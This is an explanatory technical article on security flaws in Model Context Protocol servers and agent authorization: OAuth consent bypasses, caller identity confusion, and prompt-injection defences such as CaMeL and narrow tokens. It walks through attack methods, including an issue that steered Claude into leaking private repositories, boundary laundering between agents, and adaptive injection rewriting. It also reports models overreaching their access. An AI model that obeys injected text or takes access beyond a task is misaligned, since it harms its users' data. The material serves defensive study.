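The timing in step 4 matters because the notes server treats the cookie as evidence that somebody pressed "Allow" in this browser. If the server set the cookie when it displayed the page, any browser that had opened the page would have the cookie too. An attacker who could predict or choose the `state` value would then need Dana only to load the page, not to approve anything.

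Tying `state` to the browser stops a second attack, in which the attacker gives consent himself. He connects his client to the notes server in his own browser and presses "Allow". The notes server redirects him to the storage service, but he stops there, copies the address and sends it to Dana. When she opens it, she skips the notes server's consent page. The storage service recognizes `notes-proxy` and redirects her to the notes server with a valid code and `state`. Unless the notes server checks the cookie, it can't distinguish her browser from the one in which he gave consent.

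Obsidian Security found a way around this check too. The notes server doesn't yet know who the user is, so the cookie identifies only a browser. An attacker who controls any subdomain of the notes company's site, such as an abandoned marketing page, can plant his own cookie in Dana's browser before he sends her the copied address. The cookie and the `state` then match, because both are his. Starting the cookie's name with `__Host-` prevents this, because browsers then restrict the cookie to the exact host that set it.

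Step 1 is also harder without a known user, because a proxy that relies on the storage service for sign-in can't look up Dana's approvals until she has signed in there. The rules therefore allow it to keep approvals in cookies. A proxy could instead ask for consent after she returns from the storage service and before it issues its own code. Dana would then see the attacker's client name even if he had sent her a copied address. But the notes server would already have collected a storage token for a client she hadn't agreed to, and the current rules require consent first.

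*Securing MCP servers* documents a library from the network company Cloudflare that implements the required order. The library keeps the sign-in request on the server and puts only a single-use reference in the consent form, so a forged form can't approve a different client. It can also remember approvals, but only for the same combination of client, redirect URI and permissions. The developer still writes the consent page and must neutralize any code hidden in the client's name, because the attacker chooses that name.

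### A return address that others can change

After Dana finishes at the storage service, the notes server needs the client's return address to send her back. It can store the address and use `state` as a random reference to it, or write the address into `state` itself. The second design needs no storage, and Zhou and colleagues found that 40 of the 81 proxies they tested passed routing information this way.

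`state` travels through the browser, so anyone who starts a sign-in can read and change it. The attacker starts an ordinary sign-in, decodes `state`, replaces the return address with his own and sends Dana the altered link. She signs in at the storage service as usual. The notes server then decodes `state`, finds the attacker's address and sends the authorization code there. The attacker doesn't need a registered client of his own. He doesn't need a consent cookie either, because the attack also works if Dana approves the storage service's page, which again names only the notes company.

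In one case Zhou and colleagues describe, the MCP server managed database projects, including queries and changes to the databases' structure. Their remedy is to use the random reference and keep the return address on the server. Digitally signing `state` would also expose any alteration. Neither measure is enough alone, because an attacker can register his own client, start a sign-in and send Dana the resulting link without changing anything. The notes server must still check that the returning browser is the one in which someone gave consent.

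### PKCE on the first hop only

The protocol requires MCP clients to use PKCE, but the notes server isn't acting as an MCP client when it signs in to the storage service. A proxy can therefore require a PKCE challenge from Dana's agent but send none when it signs in itself, as a tenth of the servers in the same study did.

A thief who steals Dana's storage code can't exchange it himself, because he doesn't have the notes company's secret, but he can get the notes server to exchange it for him. He starts a sign-in in his own browser and, when the storage service sends him back, replaces his code with Dana's. The `state` check passes because the `state` and the cookie are both his. The notes server then exchanges her code and connects her files to his session. If the notes server had sent the storage service a fresh challenge for each sign-in, the exchange would fail because the verifier from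 his sign-in wouldn't match the challenge from hers.

An attacker has to obtain the code before the notes server uses it, which is hard if the connection is encrypted and the code expires quickly. Zhou and colleagues detected the gap by examining recorded traffic, so they found that a protection was missing but did not observe a completed theft. The gap is easy to close where the third-party service supports PKCE. Cloudflare's example does so for GitHub by storing the verifier with the sign-in request and sending it when the user returns.

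### Documented cases

Obsidian Security, which sells monitoring for online business software, reported several of these flaws to operators in July and August 2025. It says the operators fixed them in late September and the Model Context Protocol added explicit guidance on 25 November.

One server, which the company doesn't name, never asked users for consent because its operator had marked the MCP proxy as a trusted client in its own sign-in system. The proxy also wrote the return address into `state`, so an attacker could put his own address there and send the link to a victim, without registering a client. The server passed its internal credentials through to the client, so the stolen token contained the victim's username and access key, and the attacker could use them to call the operator's systems directly.

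The other server belonged to the payments company Square and gave agents access to merchants' records and transactions. It did have its own consent page. The researchers registered a test client, approved it themselves, copied the address of Square's sign-in service and opened it as the victim. Because the victim had already given approval, Square's service showed no consent prompt. The resulting token gave the researchers access to merchant profiles, transaction history and bank account details. Anyone who had previously authorized the Square MCP server was exposed.

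Someone else had already reported the flaw to Square, which then restricted the redirect addresses that new clients could register. Clients registered before the change kept their old addresses, so the researchers' attack still worked. Restricting addresses shuts out an attacker's website, but the operator also has to review the addresses already registered.

These examples demonstrate the attack well because the researchers carried it from the link to the tool call. They used test accounts, and the post reports no thefts by anyone else and gives no number of affected users. The post's third example, on the website builder Wix, is weaker because the researchers altered an address file on their own machine to imitate a hijacked Wix subdomain. This showed that the cookie lacked the `__Host-` prefix, but it did not show that an attacker could have taken over a subdomain.

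The same faults appeared in FastMCP, a popular Python framework for building MCP servers. They matter more in a framework because developers inherit its behaviour. In October 2025 its maintainers disclosed that versions before 2.13.0 were vulnerable to the basic attack when used with Entra ID, Microsoft's sign-in service, which doesn't support dynamic registration. Miggo's copy of the advisory, *GHSA-c2jp-c369-7pvx*, describes how the victim saw no prompt because their earlier approval was remembered.

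By March 2026 FastMCP asked for consent, but its maintainers disclosed a second flaw. The code that received users back from the third-party service didn't check that the same browser had given the consent, so an attacker could approve his own client and send the link to a victim, as at Square. The protocol's guidance had described this check four months earlier. OSV's *FastMCP* (2026) rates the flaw 8.2 out of 10 and lists 3.2.0 as the fixed version. According to GCVE, the finder confirmed the attack only with GitHub but concluded from the code that it would work with any provider that skips its consent page.

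Similar faults predate MCP. In *Back to the Future*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference, Luo (2025) recalls earlier findings of one-click takeovers and privacy leaks on 24 large platforms that connect users' accounts, including voice assistants and workflow tools. These faults arose because the platforms linked accounts to the wrong user during OAuth sign-in.

### Would Dana read the page?

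Once the notes server asks for consent, its security depends partly on whether Dana notices a strange address and refuses. Neither Obsidian Security nor Zhou and colleagues measured how many users would do so.

The page should help. Dana didn't ask to connect anything, so a request for access to her files is itself a warning, which she doesn't get in the silent attack. The page also shows where the code will go, which the attacker can't easily disguise.

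But he can still invent a reason for the request, use her agent's name and buy a look-alike domain. Each new tool behind a proxy can also bring two consent pages, one from the proxy and one from the service behind it, and Dana has to approve both to get any work done. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, includes consent fatigue, the habit of approving requests without reading them. If every legitimate connection trains her to press "Allow", she is probably more likely to approve an occasional malicious one.

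Better consent pages can't fully solve this problem, because with a `localhost` address even an accurate page looks the same for Dana's agent and for an impostor on her laptop.

A safer design therefore leaves less for the user to judge. Obsidian Security observed operators accepting only redirect addresses that outsiders can't easily control, such as `localhost` and approved domains. This protects users who press "Allow" without reading, but it also shuts out new web-based agents. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that an authorization server automatically redirect users only to addresses it trusts. For other addresses, the server may inform the user and rely on their decision.

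If the files belong to Dana's employer, she may also be the wrong person to ask, as the identity-security vendor SlashID argues about consent screens in enterprises. An administrator can instead approve some agents for everyone and refuse the rest. The administrator has more time than Dana to examine each redirect address, but his mistakes affect the whole company.

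## Deputies that cannot tell who is asking

Dana's consent determines which agent may connect to the notes server, but not whose request each later tool call carries out. A server can lose that information if it stores one authorization and uses it for every caller. A language model can lose it because it receives Dana's words and the words in a stranger's document as one text. Both failures can happen even when every token involved is valid.

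### One sign-in for every caller

Suppose Dana runs a notes server on her laptop but sets it to accept requests over the network so she can also use it from her tablet. She signs in to the storage service once, and the server keeps the storage token in memory. Later, in a café, a stranger on the same wireless network sends the server a `read_note` request. The server uses its storage token to fetch the note and returns it. The stranger has stolen no credential, and the storage service has received a valid token from the program Dana approved.

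*Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) calls this caller identity confusion. The server doesn't tie an authorization to the caller who obtained it, so later tool calls from other callers inherit it. In its threat model, the attacker has no credentials and no control over the server, and needs only a legitimate user who has already signed in and a way to send tool calls to the same server.

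Some servers check nothing, and others authorize once and reuse the result for later callers. A smaller number tie the authorization to the caller and ask again when a new caller appears. Huang and colleagues attribute the reuse to the server's position behind a model. The model may run at another company that doesn't pass on the user's identity, so developers have the user sign in directly and then store the result.

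They don't consider this a flaw in the MCP specification, which permits servers to reuse an authorization but leaves its scope to the developer. MCP's rules for remote servers do require a token with every request. A server can still use one person's credential for someone else if it checks that token but ignores it when choosing a stored credential, or if its developer wrote it for one user and somebody later gave others access to it.

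### What the study of 6,137 servers found

Searching a server's code for a sign-in function wouldn't reveal this fault, because the function may run only once. Huang and colleagues therefore wrote a program, MCPAuthChecker, that examines each tool in three stages:

1. It finds the point where an incoming tool call starts to run the server's own code. It recognizes seven ways in which developers register tools.
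2. It follows the code from there to any sensitive operation, such as running a command, reading a file or contacting another service, and looks for a check that applies to this particular call.
3. If the code contains a check but may not run it every time, the program starts the server and sends test calls. A call that succeeds without an authorization failure counts against the server.

The researchers compared the program's results with their own inspection of 100 projects. The program found 94% of the tools in Python projects and all of them in JavaScript and TypeScript projects. It detected roughly nine in ten authorization checks, with false alarms in 4% to 5% of cases. These figures don't capture a weakness in the third stage. The paper doesn't describe a second caller with a different identity, so a server that correctly recognized a returning caller might also fail the test.

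The team ran the program on 6,137 open-source servers and classed 2,846 of them (46.4%) as insecure. Adding up the figures that the study gives by popularity produces this breakdown:

| What the server's code does | Servers | Share of 5,400 |
|---|---|---|
| Checks authorization on each call | 2,554 | 47.3% |
| Never checks | 1,279 | 23.7% |
| Checks once and reuses the result | 242 | 4.5% |
| Checks while running, but relies on stored state or partial checks | 1,639 | 30.4% |

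The last three rows add up to more than 2,846, so some servers appear in more than one row. The secure and insecure servers total 5,400, and the paper doesn't account for the other 737. If the program couldn't analyse them, 52.7% of the servers it did analyse are insecure.

The 242 servers in the third row best fit the definition of caller identity confusion. Some servers that never check, such as a calculator, have no authority to misuse, but one that starts with somebody's Slack key will use it for anyone who calls. The headline figure therefore measures how often a check on each call is missing, and the share of servers that would confuse one caller with another could be far smaller.

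The researchers also tested code on their own machines rather than live services. Many MCP servers communicate only through standard input and output, so only the application that started the server can call it. To test every server the same way, the program put a proxy in front of each one, which let other callers reach local servers too. A local server that failed the test is dangerous only if somebody exposes it to other callers, as Dana did with hers.

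Popularity did not indicate that a server was secure. Of the 66 classified servers with more than 1,000 GitHub stars, 23 (35%) were secure, compared with 48% of the least popular group.

In a separate review of 87 projects with more than 1,000 stars, the team found eight with authentication flaws that could let an attacker run commands on the server's machine. Two of the eight already had CVE numbers for similar flaws, and the maintainers of a third had already repaired it. The team was still reporting the other five, and had confirmed a repair with the maintainers of one of them.

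Huang and colleagues use their term broadly. Some of the servers they describe signed in to Slack or Amazon's cloud once, with powerful credentials, and reused those credentials for every later call. Anyone who could reach such a server could read a company's messages or its cloud bills, and the logs at Slack or Amazon would show the company's own account. Those cases match the definition. Another server, for the version-control tool Git, carelessly passed its callers' input into a system command without authenticating them, but this didn't involve any user's earlier authorization.

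### Tying a stored authorization to its caller

Huang and colleagues recommend that a server open a separate session for each caller, record the caller's token and identity in it, and check every tool call against that record. Operators could not rely on their sample code as written, because it identifies callers by a name they supply themselves, and a caller could give someone else's name. The code also depends on sessions, which MCP dropped in July 2026.

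Under the current rules, the notes server can apply the same idea to each request:

1. Verify the access token's signature, expiry and audience.
2. Read the issuer, the user number and the client identifier from the verified token.
3. Look up the storage token filed under exactly that combination, for example `auth.notes.example`, `user-4471` and the identifier of Dana's agent.
4. If there is no entry, ask this caller to connect a storage account, and never fall back on another entry.

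The combination includes the issuer because two sign-in services may both have a `user-4471`. It includes the client because Dana's approval of her own agent shouldn't extend to the transcription tool. Servers already have to store state handles under the user's verified identity, and they need to store credentials the same way. Dana could go back to connecting to the server on her laptop through standard input and output, or require a token from every caller, including those on her own network.

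Huang and colleagues also consider confining the server, for instance in a container that can reach only certain files. That limits what a stranger can do, but the server still accepts the stranger's requests.

A company that uses one powerful key for all its customers has no separate credentials to look up, so its server must work out what each caller may do with the shared key. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of an employee who asks an agent for everybody's salaries. The employee is properly signed in but isn't allowed to access the personnel database, while the agent's own account is. The framework defines a confused deputy by cases like this, where the agent has a permission that the signed-in user lacks. The agent should have acted with the user's permissions instead of its own.

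### A valid token and a stranger's instructions

In the best-known demonstration of prompt injection through MCP, the caller was the right one, so verifying it would not have helped. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an experiment with GitHub, where programmers keep code in public or private repositories. Anyone can open an issue, usually a bug report, on a public repository.

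The security company's researchers set up a GitHub account with a public repository for a Pac-Man game and several private ones. They connected the account to Anthropic's Claude Desktop through GitHub's official MCP server, then opened an issue on the game's repository that contained instructions to the agent. When the user asked the agent to look at the open issues, the model, Claude 4 Opus, treated those instructions as if they came from the user.

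| Tool call | Who wanted it | Did the user's account have the right? |
|---|---|---|
| Read the issues in the public repository | The user | Yes |
| Read the private repositories | The author of the issue | Yes |
| Propose a change to the public repository, with the private details in it | The author of the issue | Yes |

The proposed change, which anyone could read, named the private repositories and gave the user's salary and plans to move to South America.

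The user had connected the account himself, and the token went only to the service it was meant for, so an audience check would have passed. Proof of possession would have passed too, since the rightful client sent every request. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* notes that the experiment used no bug in the server, which works with the user's account. Invariant Labs calls its finding a critical vulnerability in GitHub's server, but it also says, more accurately, that the server's code has no flaw and that GitHub can't solve the problem alone.

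The experiment shows that the attack is possible, but the company gives no success rate and ran the test on its own account. Claude Desktop also asks users to confirm each tool call unless they have chosen "Always Allow". Invariant Labs says that many users choose this setting, but gives no figure.

It proposes limiting an agent to one repository per session. A program outside the model compares the repository named in each call with the one named before, so it would have stopped the second call in the table. It would also stop a user from having the agent copy a fix from one project to another. A token limited to the public repository would have prevented this leak as well, but the user would need a separate token for other work.

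### Is prompt injection a confused deputy problem?

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C, its technical director for platforms research. He recommends treating prompt injection as the exploitation of an "inherently confusable deputy".

David C starts from a comparison with SQL injection that many developers make. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a form, and the website passes it to the database, which runs it. Developers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's input separately, so the database never runs the input. A language model has no such separation. It receives one sequence of tokens and predicts the next token, whether the earlier ones came from the developer, the user or a stranger. His example is a recruiter's system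 that scores CVs, where a candidate hides a sentence telling the system to approve him.

The argument for calling this a confused deputy has four steps:

1. The agent holds authority that the attacker lacks.
2. The attacker supplies only text, and the text names what he wants the agent to act on.
3. The services behind the tools check the agent's authority and nothing else.
4. The agent therefore uses its authority for the attacker.

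The GitHub experiment fits each step. It also fits Karp's definition, because whoever wrote the issue designated what the agent should read, but it doesn't fit the definition in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, because the signed-in user owned the private repositories.

The two definitions call for different fixes. Under the narrower one, the agent should act only with its user's permissions. That rule would have protected the salary database in the framework's example, but it would not have stopped the GitHub attack, because GitHub's server already followed it. To prevent both, the operator must check what the author of the text is allowed to do, even though that person never signed in.

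*Silent Egress* (2026) identifies another difference. A classical deputy such as Tymshare's compiler serves several parties, and it can be unclear which one it is serving at a given moment. An agent that reads a web page is still serving its user, but what the user intended is in doubt. Tymshare's partial repair, in which the compiler declared whose authority it was using, would not help here. Dana's agent has only her authority, so it would make the same declaration for her own request and for an injected one.

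*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) treats the model as an untrusted component that turns text into proposed tool calls. In the paper's account, the deputy is the ordinary code around the model, which carries out any call with a known tool name and well-formed arguments. Mellafe Zuvic examined the public code of three sets of software for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the payment company Stripe's toolkit. All three let a developer limit which tools the model can call, but by default none of them checks the values in a call, such as the account that is to receive a payment, against a policy before running it.

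This description of the problem is more useful because nobody knows how to make a model immune to misleading text, but programmers can change the code that executes its calls.

### Can anyone repair this deputy?

David C objects to comparing prompt injection with the confused deputy mainly because a model, unlike a classical confused deputy, can't be repaired. The compiler at Tymshare only needed to receive an open file instead of a file name. He argues that developers can make injection rarer and less harmful, and that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use of the technology.

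Models differ widely in how easily injected text misleads them. Mellafe Zuvic cites a companion test of 27 models in which the injected text presented a forbidden action as a necessary part of the user's task. Twelve cheaper models attempted the action in 60% of trials on average, compared with 19% for fifteen leading models, one of which never attempted it. The test took place in a closed environment and measured attempts, not successful attacks.

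Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 injected attacks in their test without any added defence. They warn that this does not show that the model is immune, because the test used fixed attacks, and in a large exercise, attackers who adapted their methods succeeded against every leading model they tried.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much tests with fixed attacks can overstate a defence's effectiveness. Its program has a language model rewrite an injection repeatedly, told only whether the last version worked. The filter PIGuard blocked every fixed attack on an agent that used GPT-4o-mini, but 28% of the rewritten attacks succeeded. Several defences failed in this way, though designs that restrict what an agent can do held up better than filters.

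So the objection holds for models as far as anyone has measured. But an agent containing a model may still be fixable, because its other code can decide what the model's output can cause. David C likewise recommends safeguards that don't depend on a model. He quotes a rule from a public exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges drop to that party's. Under this rule, Dana's agent would lose access to her notes as soon as it opened a stranger's document. That would protect her salary notes, but she could no longer ask the agent to compare the document with them.

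### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) tries to keep such tasks possible. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published it in 2025. It builds on a two-model design that Willison proposed in 2023, in which a privileged model plans and never sees untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools.

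Suppose Dana asks her agent to find out what the team decided about the budget in March and send the answer to Tom. The privileged model receives only this request and a description of the tools, and writes a short program:

```
notes  = search_notes("budget March")
answer = quarantined_model("What was decided?", notes)
send_message(to="tom@team.example", text=answer)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary code, then runs the program line by line. It passes the notes to the quarantined model and stores the reply as a value. If a note contains an instruction to look up Dana's salary, the instruction reaches only the quarantined model, which can't call tools. The program has no step that searches for salaries, and nothing in the notes can add one.

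The two-model design alone leaves a gap. If Dana had asked the agent to send the answer to the address given in the notes, anyone who could edit the notes could choose the address, and the program would run exactly as planned. CaMeL therefore attaches labels to every value. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe them, one label records the value's sources and the other records who may read it. In Dana's case the labels might be:

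| Value | Sources | Readers |
|---|---|---|
| Tom's address, as Dana typed it | Dana | Dana |
| `notes` | The notes server | Dana and the people she shares the notes with |
| `answer` | The notes server and the quarantined model | Dana and the people she shares the notes with |

A value made from other values inherits their labels. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that checks the arguments and their labels and allows or blocks the call. One policy might require that a message's recipient address come from Dana, which stops the swapped address. Another might require that the recipient be allowed to read the text, so a message containing the budget notes would go to Tom only if Dana has shared them with him.

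CaMeL calls these labels capabilities, but they restrict where a piece of data may go, which is closer to the older idea of information-flow control. Holding a capability in Hardy's sense gives access to something, and holding one of these labels doesn't. CaMeL resembles Hardy's solution in another respect. The customer at Tymshare could name the billing file, but the author of a note can't name a tool or an object that the program doesn't already use.

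The attacker can still write a false sentence about the budget. It may pass through the quarantined model into the message, and Tom will then read the wrong figure. CaMeL controls which actions happen and where data goes, but it can't verify that the data is true.

### Scores and costs

The usual test for such defences is AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, messaging, banking and travel software. Attackers' instructions are hidden in some of the material the agent reads. *SecureClaw* (2026), which introduces a rival defence, reports running CaMeL's published code on the whole benchmark. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks when there was no attack, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. SecureClaw's developers had to adapt CaMeL's code to their test and had an interest in the comparison, so a careful installation of CaMeL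 might complete more than 29.

Policy checks account for part of the drop in completed tasks. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks and found that switching on its policy checks halved the number it completed. Without the checks, an attacker who controls a recipient's address can still redirect money or data, so turning them off removes the protection that the labels were meant to add.

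Even without policies, CaMeL reduces what an agent can do. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested it with five models on 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks that one agent divides among four specialized agents. They had removed 29 tasks that were impossible as written. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Fable 5.

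Much of the loss arises because CaMeL's privileged model must write code to handle tool replies it will never see, whereas an ordinary agent can read a reply and work out its format. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a description of every tool's output before CaMeL performed reasonably. Stronger models write better programs from such descriptions, which probably explains why they lose less.

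CaMeL also takes more time and computing. *ToolFence* (2026) found it significantly slower than lightweight defences that filter or rearrange the model's input. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which applies the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen, reports token use 1.88 times that of an undefended agent. Dana might accept the extra time and computing for a task that handles payments, but she might not for hundreds of routine searches a day.

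### Leaks in the labels

CaMeL came without a proof that its labels catch every forbidden flow, and Garby and colleagues describe two that they miss. The first is an old problem in information-flow control. In a simplified version, a program sets a public marker to "high" and changes it to "low" if Dana's salary is below 50,000. It then emails an outsider only if the marker is still "high". If the program changes the marker, CaMeL labels it secret because the change depends on the salary. If the salary is 50,000 or more, the program skips that step, the marker keeps its public label, and CaMeL lets the email go. An outsider who receives it can infer that Dana earns at least 50,000.

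The second leak is in the code around the interpreter, which runs the program again after a failure. CaMeL doesn't track this outer loop. Whether a policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal one yes-or-no fact about the secret, and enough attempts could reveal all of it.

An outsider can't write either program, because the privileged model never reads the outsider's text. Both leaks therefore seem to weaken CaMeL's guarantee more than they help an ordinary attacker. They matter if the planning model is untrustworthy or writes such a program by accident.

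Garby and colleagues built a small programming language for agents in which every operation carries labels along, and they used a computer to check their proof that untrusted or secret values can't influence results they shouldn't. Developers must write any exception into the program, where a reviewer can find it. With its protections always on, their agent completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without policies, and it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. The test covered only banking, and the proof concerns information flow under the developer's chosen policy, so it doesn't guarantee that every attack will fail.

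CaMeL checks each tool call when it happens, so it has no natural way to enforce a rule that something must happen before the task ends, for example that the agent must resolve or escalate every incident ticket it opens. It can require approval before the agent cuts a computer off from the network, but a plan without the approval step fails only when it reaches that point, after the earlier steps have used time and computing. CaMeLoT, a system by Nikolaou and colleagues, converts the privileged model's program into a diagram of all its possible steps and checks the rule against every path before the program runs, so an unsafe plan fails before it has sent a message or deleted a file. If a path breaks the rule, CaMeLoT reports that path to the privileged model, which tries to write a better program. The diagram simplifies loops, so CaMeLoT may reject some safe programs.

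### When agents hand work to agents

Peters-Gill and colleagues found a way around CaMeL that works even when its labels are correct. They asked three agents to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague named Julie on Slack. One agent read the database, one sent messages, and an orchestrator directed both. Each ran CaMeL separately, with GPT-5.2 as both models and no policies. The researchers hid an instruction in the database to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

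The first two agents correctly treated the text as data and kept it from their planning models. The orchestrator's program then inserted the summary into the sentence "Send this summary to Julie via Slack" and passed it to the messaging agent. That agent treated the whole message as its user's request. Its privileged model read the hidden instruction and wrote a program with an extra step that emailed the data to the outsider.

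The researchers call this boundary laundering, because untrusted text becomes trusted when it crosses from one agent to the next. The labels existed inside the orchestrator but were not included in the message. The researchers also prove that in any system with more than one agent, at least one tool that returns untrusted data, and agents flexible enough to use one result in the next request, some user request will let that data change the plan. The proof doesn't show how common such requests are.

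The proposed repair, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into an instruction and a set of values. The receiving agent's privileged model receives the instruction but not the values, which keep their labels. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains material from a tool's output.

To test it, they divided AgentDojo's tools among specialized agents and ran 949 attacks on each of five models:

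| Defence | Attacks that succeeded, average of five models |
|---|---|
| None | 12.9% |
| CaMeL in each agent separately | 0.2% |
| Multi-CaMeL | 0.0% |

The 12.9% comes mostly from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The 0.2% is about nine successful attacks out of 4,745, all through boundary laundering. Separate copies of CaMeL therefore stopped nearly all the attacks in this benchmark, but those attacks were not written to exploit the gap, and an attacker who knew about it would probably do better. Multi-CaMeL reduced task completion on AssetOpsBench by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models. All these tests ran without policies, so they show that attackers couldn't add steps to a plan, but they don't rule out attackers corrupting the data in it.

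### Requests that leave the action open

Attackers can also influence a plan without adding to it, because untrusted data may decide which of its branches runs. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* reports attacks that imitate cookie notices, which an agent has good reason to click. Adding more models to inspect the screen didn't solve this, because the checks either missed fakes or blocked genuine notices.

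The user's wording also matters. Ma and colleagues sorted tasks by how much the user leaves to the material the agent reads. In the first group, the user states the action and its details. In the second, the user states the action but leaves the details to a document. In the third, the user asks the agent to do whatever the document calls for, and attacks succeeded far more often there than in the other two.

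Dana can ask her agent to summarize the open issues on a project, and CaMeL can write that program in advance. If she asks it to deal with the issues, the people who wrote them decide what has to be done, and one of them may be an attacker. The planner has to read the issues to write that program, which exposes it to any instructions they contain. Dana can avoid this by asking for the summary first and then telling the agent which issues to fix, which takes her an extra minute and leaves the decision with her.

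## Limiting, checking and revoking an agent's authority

An agent that reads other people's text will sometimes propose a tool call its user never wanted. Whether the call does harm depends on what the agent's credentials permit and who checks them. Designers of shared computers faced much the same problem fifty years ago. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists eight design principles, four of which bear directly on tokens.

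| Principle | Definition | What it asks of Dana's agent and notes server |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Every program and user works with the fewest privileges the job needs | A token that only reads, if the job is reading |
| Complete mediation | The system checks every access to every object for authority | A check on every tool call, in addition to the sign-in |
| Fail-safe defaults | Access depends on a permission, so the answer is no unless a rule allows it | A new tool stays closed until somebody opens it |
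| Separation of privilege | Where feasible, access takes two keys held apart | Deleting notes takes the agent's token and something the agent can't produce |

Saltzer and Schroeder offered these principles as warnings rather than absolute rules. Least privilege is especially hard to apply to an agent, because the job of Dana's agent changes with each sentence she types, whereas a compiler's job is known when somebody installs it.

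### Three permissions and one thief

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) applies least privilege through scopes. Its security page recommends starting with a small set of scopes for low-risk operations and requesting more when the agent first attempts something privileged. The server should then name every scope the operation needs at once, so that the user doesn't have to approve one permission, retry and approve another.

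Suppose the notes server offers read, write and delete, and Dana has 400 notes. A token could then allow any of 3 × 400 = 1,200 actions.

| What the thief copies | What he can do | Share of the 1,200 |
|---|---|---|
| One broad token | Read, write and delete every note | 1,200 |
| The read token alone | Read every note | 400 |
| The write token alone | Change every note | 400 |
| The delete token alone | Delete every note | 400 |
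| A file holding all three narrow tokens | Read, write and delete every note | 1,200 |

Splitting the token therefore helps only if the thief doesn't get all the pieces, and issuing them at different times can prevent that. If Dana deletes notes in one hour of a thirty-day month and the delete token lasts an hour, a thief who copies her files once at a random moment has a 1 in 720 chance of finding it. Storing a refresh token for deletion would remove that protection.

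The permissions also overlap more than the count suggests. A thief with a write token can replace every note with a blank page, so unless the server keeps old versions, that token allows most of the damage a delete token would.

MCP's procedure tends to produce the broad token anyway. The client adds each new scope to the ones it already had, so servers don't need to track what each client holds, and a long task doesn't lose a permission halfway through. But the Model Context Protocol authorization page describes no step for dropping a scope when the job is done. After Dana's first deletion, her agent holds the token in the table's top row, and cancelling it interrupts all her other work too.

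### This file, for this task

Answering Dana's question about the March budget might require reading three notes, but the read token covers 400. The notes company could try using one scope per note. A scope is only a string, and the Model Context Protocol allows a server to choose the scopes it requires based on a call's arguments, so a request for one note could require `notes:read:budget-march`.

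This quickly becomes impractical. Dana would face a consent page for each new note, and the authorization server, perhaps run by another company, would have to understand the names. A search also has to look through all the notes before anyone knows which ones matter.

A scope can limit an agent to one file more easily than to one task, because it doesn't record why a call is made or when the job is finished. Ten minutes after Dana has her answer, a sentence in a shared document could lead her agent to open the same budget note again under the same scope. A scope sets an upper limit on what an agent can do, and that limit has to be wide enough for everything the agent might legitimately do before the token expires.

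Relying on the agent to restrain itself within that limit doesn't work well either. *OverAct* (2026) tested whether seven models from four families accessed more information than the user's request strictly required. Under its deliberately strict criterion, such overreach was widespread, and it rose sharply as requests became vaguer. Asking the model to go back and remove unnecessary access helped more than asking it to justify each access. The overreach happened without an attacker, and many people give assistants vague requests.

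### What narrower credentials prevented

Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, measured what happens when a token does fit the task. Most tests of agent defences run the agent again for each defence, so a difference in the results may come from the model choosing differently. He had the model choose once and then sent the identical request to a simulated service under four kinds of credential:

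1. A broad token for the task, with no limit on actions or resources.
2. A token that lists the permitted actions and resources.
3. The same kind of token with DPoP.
4. The same permissions, checked by Open Policy Agent, a separate program that evaluates rules.

The 128 scenarios covered files, calendars, mail and payments. In each, the agent read a text with a hidden instruction while doing an ordinary task. Five small models, with three to eight billion parameters, ran every scenario ten times.

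| Model | Requests outside the task | Carried out under the broad token | Carried out under any of the three narrow settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 636 | 454 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 522 | 484 | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 629 | 465 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 154 | 133 | 0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 113 | 113 | 0 |

Under the broad token, between 8.9% and 37.8% of valid decisions made after the model had seen the hidden text led to harm, depending on the model. Any correct implementation of the narrow settings scores zero, because the study counts a request as harmful if it falls outside the task's permitted actions and resources, and those settings reject exactly such requests. The comparison between the first two columns of numbers is more useful. It shows that 405 of the 2,054 bad requests failed even under the broad token, and a less careful test would have counted them as stopped by the defence.

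None of the settings, including the narrow ones, refused any of the 2,463 permitted requests that the models made after reading the hidden text. After a refusal, the models continued safely in 54% to 100% of cases, but "safely" includes doing nothing, and the experiment didn't check whether the final answer was right. In a smaller trial on AgentDojo, attacks succeeded in 11 of 24 runs with broad permissions and in none with narrow ones. The agent finished 5 tasks with broad permissions and 6 with narrow ones, and these counts are too small to show a difference in usefulness.

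Hagverdiyev wrote the permissions for every scenario by hand. Dana's notes company can't do that for each sentence she types, so the experiment shows that the right limits help but not how to obtain them. The experiment also used models much weaker than those in current products.

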